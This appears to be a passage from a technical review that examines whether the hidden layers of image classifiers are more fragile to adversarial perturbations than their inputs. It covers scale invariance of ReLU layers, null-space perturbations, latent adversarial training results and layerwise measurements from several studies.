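Searching hidden layers would be worthwhile if a small change there altered the predicted class more easily than a small change to the image. DLV's experiments don't show whether this is true, because its search in the plane also switched to much finer steps when it moved to the hidden layer. A direct comparison needs a way to decide when a change to pixels is as large as a change to hidden units.

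### Comparing radii across layers

The hidden values in a ReLU network have no fixed scale, because max(0, c·u) = c·max(0, u) for any positive number c. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 10 makes its outputs ten times larger. Dividing the next layer's weights by 10, while leaving its biases alone, cancels this change, so every image gets the same class scores as before. This also holds with max-pooling between the two layers, because the largest value in each window also grows tenfold.

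But the safe radius at the hidden layer, meaning the largest change to its units that is guaranteed not to change the class, is now ten times larger too. In the two-unit network that predicts class B if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5, the input x = 0.2 gives the activation (0.2, 0). The class changes once both units rise by more than 0.65, so the L∞ radius is 0.65. After the rescaling, the activation is (2, 0), the sum must exceed 15, and the radius is 6.5. Both versions compute the same function and have a safe radius of 1.3 at the input, but the hidden layer looks half as robust as the input in the first version and five times as robust in the second.

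Raw radii at different layers are therefore not comparable. DLV's range of [−1, 1] may be a drastic change at one layer and a negligible one at another. Using the same range for four networks doesn't make their results comparable either.

One remedy is to divide the change by the size of the activation. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this in its "Layer Vulnerability Score". *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning* (2023) does something similar for weights, setting the perturbation size as a multiple of the original parameters' norm. In the two-unit network, the relative radius is 0.65/0.2 = 3.25 before the rescaling and 6.5/2 = 3.25 after it.

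This removes the problem of scale but not of offsets. If a unit is above zero for every image, one can add 100 to its bias and adjust the next layer's biases to cancel the effect. The class scores of those images stay the same, but the activation is much larger, so any given change is smaller relative to it.

The number of dimensions also affects the comparison between layers. A change of 0.1 in every value has an L2 norm of 38.8 for a VGG16 input image, 179.2 for the first convolution's output and 6.4 for the first fully connected layer. Dividing by the norm of the activation does not fully correct for this. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples at an L2 distance of order ‖x‖/√d from an input x with d dimensions. Relative to ‖x‖, that distance shrinks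 as 1/√d, so, constants aside, it is about 14 times smaller for an image of 150,528 numbers than for one of 784. The theorem concerns random networks and input images, but it suggests that a layer can look fragile in relative terms just because it has many dimensions.

### Directions that do not affect the output

A large change to hidden features can also have no effect. *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes harmless perturbations. If a linear layer computes Az, then adding any δ with Aδ = 0 to z leaves the layer's output unchanged, however large δ is. If the layer has n inputs and m outputs, with n larger than m and the rows of A linearly independent, these δ form a space of n − m dimensions.

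VGG16's first fully connected layer has 25,088 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so at least 20,992 independent input directions have no effect on its output. Chen and colleagues show that these directions can be counted the same way for convolutions under mild conditions. The second convolution in DLV's MNIST network turns 21,632 values into 18,432, which leaves 3,200 directions with no effect. The first convolution turns 784 pixels into 21,632 values and has no such directions.

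ReLU and max-pooling add more harmless changes because they discard information, but which changes are harmless there depends on the image.

Chen and colleagues tested perturbations ranging in size from ε to 32ε on CIFAR-10. Gaussian noise changed the network's outputs by 0.12 (root mean squared error) at the smallest size and 5.0 at the largest. Adversarial perturbations changed them by between 5.5 and 11.3. At every size, harmless perturbations changed them by less than 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error.

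How tolerant a layer seems therefore depends on how one chooses the direction of the perturbation. On average, a random change at the input of VGG16's first fully connected layer has only about 16% of its squared length in directions that affect the layer's output, whereas an attack can put all of it there. It is therefore unfair to compare two layers by applying random noise to one and an optimised attack to the other.

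It is better to compare a layer's safe radius with the shift that permitted image changes cause at that layer. Rescaling multiplies both by the same factor, and offsets cancel because the shift is a difference between two activations. The comparison should use the same norm for both and the worst direction at every layer, and it should exclude the part of each change that does not affect the next layer.

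### Attacks on the hidden layers of robust networks

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) come closest to this design in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*. They studied networks after adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. They attacked the activation at a hidden layer with projected gradient descent (PGD), running only the layers that follow. PGD takes repeated small steps that increase the network's error and moves the result back into the permitted region whenever it leaves.

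The budget at layer i was proportional to the average shift that adversarial images cause there:

εᵢ ∝ mean over test images of ‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x_adv)‖∞,

where hᵢ(x) is the activation at layer i. On all the datasets they tested, accuracy under attack was lower at the hidden layers than at the input. It generally fell with depth but rose again in the later layers, so even these results don't support a simple rule that deeper means more fragile.

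The budget passes the rescaling test, but it also makes the hidden layers likely to look weaker than the input. Suppose an adversarial image shifts the activation by no more than the budget. The hidden attack can then make the same shift directly, so a perfect hidden attack succeeds whenever the image attack does, and it can also try shifts that no image produces. Kumari and colleagues base the budget on an average, so this does not hold for every image, but the budget still biases the comparison against the hidden layers.

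In the two-unit network, all inputs within 1 of x = 0.2 get class A, and they shift each hidden unit by at most 1. A hidden-layer attack with a budget of 1 can move the activation from (0.2, 0) to (0.9, 0.7), which gets class B. No input produces (0.9, 0.7), so this class change is spurious. If an image is robust at the input, any class change at a hidden layer must be spurious.

Kumari and colleagues also estimated local Lipschitz constants. Adversarial training lowered the constant of the whole network but had no consistent effect on the constants of the later layers alone. These estimates are weaker evidence, because the rescaling by 10 would divide the later layers' constant by 10 without making the network more robust.

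### Training against hidden attacks

Kumari and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment doesn't have this problem of units, because they evaluated it by attacking images. In latent adversarial training (LAT), the network trains on adversarial images and on adversarial changes to one hidden layer at the same time. They fine-tuned adversarially trained networks with LAT for one to five passes through the training data. As controls, they continued ordinary adversarial training or added random noise at the hidden layer. The table gives accuracy under a PGD attack on the images.

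| Dataset | More adversarial training | Random hidden noise | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.75% | 93.59% | 94.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | 47.12% | 46.99% | 53.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.72% | 22.44% | 27.03% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 54.58% | 54.69% | 60.23% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 17.52% | 18.81% | 22.00% |

The gains are between four and seven points on every dataset except MNIST, where there was little room for improvement. On CIFAR-10, the advantage held when the attack took 100 steps instead of 10 (53.04% against 46.19%). The noise control shows that the direction of the hidden change matters, as expected from the work on harmless perturbations. The figures are for the best layer on each dataset, so they probably overstate the results for a layer chosen in advance.

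This is good evidence that hidden perturbations are useful in training. It doesn't show that the hidden layer was more fragile than the input, since making the later layers more tolerant could help even if they were already the more tolerant part of the network.

Kumari and colleagues also used hidden layers to attack images, which is closer to what DLV does. Their Latent Attack finds a change to a hidden layer's activation that alters the class, then looks for an image whose activation is close to the changed one, and repeats both steps. It reduced accuracy on MNIST to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for PGD on the pixels. The corresponding figures were 22.87% and 23.01% on CIFAR-100, and 47.46% and 47.41% on CIFAR-10. If attacking through hidden layers made misclassified images easy to find, the difference should have been larger. The best results also came from the first or second of the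 hidden layers they sampled rather than deeper ones, but this may be because images that match a deep activation are harder to find.

### Distorted features and retrained classifiers

Two other studies describe the hidden layers of adversarially trained networks as vulnerable, but both attack only the input images. *Adversarial Neural Pruning with Latent Vulnerability Suppression* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) defines the vulnerability of a hidden feature (here, one unit or channel) as the average absolute difference between its values for a clean image and for the attacked version. The paper averages this over the features of each layer, then over the layers. It reports that the hidden layers remain vulnerable by this measure after adversarial training.

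The measure fails the rescaling test because multiplying a layer's values by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 makes the first layer's score ten times worse without changing any prediction. A layer with large values can also dominate the network's average score. Madaan and colleagues use the score to decide what to suppress during training, and report that this improves robustness against image attacks. That result supports the training method, but it doesn't show that the score can rank layers by fragility.

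Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, froze every layer of a robust network except the last, which they retrained on ordinary images. They then attacked the images with the same L2 budget as in the original training, so the scale of the hidden layers didn't matter.

For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 3, retraining the last layer raised ordinary accuracy from 59.25% to 67.69% but cut accuracy under attack from 22.85% to 8.71%. The paper concludes that the latent space of robust models is "not inherently robust". The features evidently include some that predict the class well but are easy to disturb, and the original last layer relied on them less than the retrained one does.

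The size of the effect depends heavily on the budget. With a budget of 0.5, accuracy under attack fell only from 68.30% to 67.16% on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on CIFAR-100. For a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a budget of 3, it fell from 38.94% to 34.53%. The networks kept most of their robustness in these cases. The experiment shows that the last layer can affect accuracy under attack, but it does not compare a hidden radius with an input radius.

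### Retraining the early layers

Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, retrained much larger parts of the network. They divided two VGG and two ResNet models into six modules each, reset the modules before or after a chosen point, and retrained those modules while keeping the rest fixed. They used adversarial retraining for conventionally trained models and conventional retraining for adversarially trained ones.

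On CIFAR-10, the networks were robust only if their early modules had gone through adversarial training. Retraining only the first two modules of a robust network on ordinary images removed its robustness but had little effect on its ordinary accuracy. Adversarially retraining the late modules alone did not make a network robust. When Siddiqui and Breuel moved the cut-off through ResNet-18 one layer at a time, the first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after the seventh.

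With larger images, the pattern was less concentrated. In a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the middle modules also played a major part. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest this is partly because the initial modules contain few of the network's parameters.

These results use pixel budgets and accuracy, so they do not depend on the scale of any hidden layer. But they show which layers are effective to defend, and those may not be the most fragile ones. An early layer that stops amplifying a perturbation protects every layer after it, whereas retraining a late layer may not help if earlier layers have already mixed the perturbation with the useful signal.

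Siddiqui and Breuel go further and call it "necessary and sufficient" to retrain only the early layers. Carletti and colleagues' result at an L2 budget of 3 shows that this is not sufficient in general, because most of the robustness disappeared even though every layer before the last had been adversarially trained. But a budget of 3 is large for CIFAR-10, and the two studies hardly conflict at 0.5.

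### Clean and attacked images inside the network

Siddiqui and Breuel also compared the feature vectors of clean and attacked images using t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional points in two dimensions that is designed to keep neighbours together. In a conventionally trained ResNet-50, the two groups already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. After adversarial training, the two groups matched closely.

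*Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2024) uses t-SNE maps to score each layer. A clean image and its attacked version overlap if they are closer together on the map than the clean image is to the nearest clean image of another class. The score is the share of pairs that overlap. Because it compares two distances on the same map, rescaling the layer should have little effect on it.

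In two CIFAR-10 networks tested without any defence, scores in the first layers were close to 1. In the human-designed network, WRN-28-10, the largest drops came in the last of three groups of residual blocks, before the final classifier. Under L2 attacks, the score was below 0.4 at the 23rd of 28 convolutions. In the second network, designed by an evolutionary algorithm, the score under L∞ attacks dropped sharply at an early convolution, recovered to nearly 1, then fell to zero at the last convolution.

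So the discrepancies appear during feature extraction, as Valentim and colleagues say, but mostly late in it. This is compatible with the differences Siddiqui and Breuel saw after the first block, because a small, systematic shift can separate two groups of vectors even while every attacked image stays closer to its own original than to an image of another class. Both comparisons depend on t-SNE, which distorts distances. Valentim and colleagues also used only one trained model for each design and could not reproduce the WRN-28-10 results when they retrained it, so the location of the drops may depend on the training.

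### How early and late layers can both be responsible

Siddiqui and Breuel, like Valentim and colleagues, examine where in the network a perturbation of the image starts to have an effect. Kumari and colleagues examine a different question, how the later layers respond to direct changes in their input.

Suppose the early layers let a permitted image change shift hidden unit a by up to 3, and the later layers change the class once a shifts by 1, so the network is not robust. Retraining only the early layers so that a shifts by at most 0.6 makes the network robust. A researcher who retrained them would correctly trace the problem to the early layers.

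Suppose the later layers also change the class if a second unit, b, shifts by 0.5, but no permitted image shifts b. A direct attack on the hidden layer with a budget of 0.6 still succeeds, so a hidden-layer study would correctly report that the later layers are fragile. But the permitted images are safe, because none of them produces the activation the attack relies on.

The explanation also fits the success of latent adversarial training. Training against attacks on hidden layers increases the tolerance for shifts in both a and b. Only the increase in a helps against altered images, but no one has to know in advance which shifts images can cause.

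### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, measured how perturbations grow in ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For a clean image x and an altered version x′, they compute the mean squared change at stage k and its growth to the next stage:

dₖ = ‖zₖ(x′) − zₖ(x)‖² / Dₖ and Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / (dₖ + 0.0001),

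where zₖ is the activation and Dₖ its number of dimensions. They set a reference bound for each Aₖ from harmless-looking changes (random crops, horizontal flips and noise), at the mean plus three standard deviations.

At least one stage exceeded its bound for 87.51% of attacked images, compared with 3.57% of the others. On average, the largest Aₖ made up 70% of the total for attacked images. This largest value occurred most often at the step to the class scores in all four CIFAR-10 networks, and at the last group of convolutions in the CIFAR-100 networks and the ImageNet ResNets. In the two ImageNet VGGs, it occurred at the first stage.

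The location of the largest growth is less reliable than the exceedance rates. Multiplying a layer by 10 makes its dₖ 100 times larger, so growth appears to rise sharply entering the layer and fall sharply leaving it. The reference bounds change in nearly the same way, so the exceedance rates barely change, but the ranking of stages by Aₖ can change completely. The contrast between 87.51% and 3.57% may also be partly due to the size of the changes, since a flip alters an image far more than an attack does and so has less room to grow.

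With that caution, the results are consistent with the claim by Valentim and colleagues that attacks on undefended networks often become conspicuous in the later layers. They also make it less likely that one answer holds for all convolutional networks, since the VGG results differ between datasets.

*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) reports that the middle layers of a conventionally trained ResNet-18 keep much of the information that the output loses. A classifier based on features from several of these layers reached 46.1% accuracy on adversarial images, compared with 4.9% for the standard network and 50.74% after adversarial training. The 46.1% figure could be too optimistic if the attacks targeted only the standard output, because they may then have been a weak test of a classifier that uses other layers.

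*DeepProv* (2025) supports the retraining results. It repairs trained networks one layer at a time, and repairs to early layers brought the largest gains in accuracy under attack, up to 77% in one case, though that network was not an image classifier. The paper's explanation is that perturbations affect the first layers immediately and then spread.

*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) changes hidden activations directly, but during training and mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. Li allows smaller changes at shallow layers, reasoning that more of the network remains to amplify them. This would make an early hidden layer more sensitive than a late one to a change of the same size, the opposite of the claim that fragility grows with depth. But the argument relies on an upper bound from Lipschitz constants, which depend on the scale of each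 layer, so it does not establish which layers are more fragile either.

The newer measurements therefore refine the account of where image perturbations grow. But they do not repeat Kumari and colleagues' direct attacks on hidden layers while allowing only activations that an image can produce. Without such a test, there is no good evidence that deeper layers are generally more fragile than the input.
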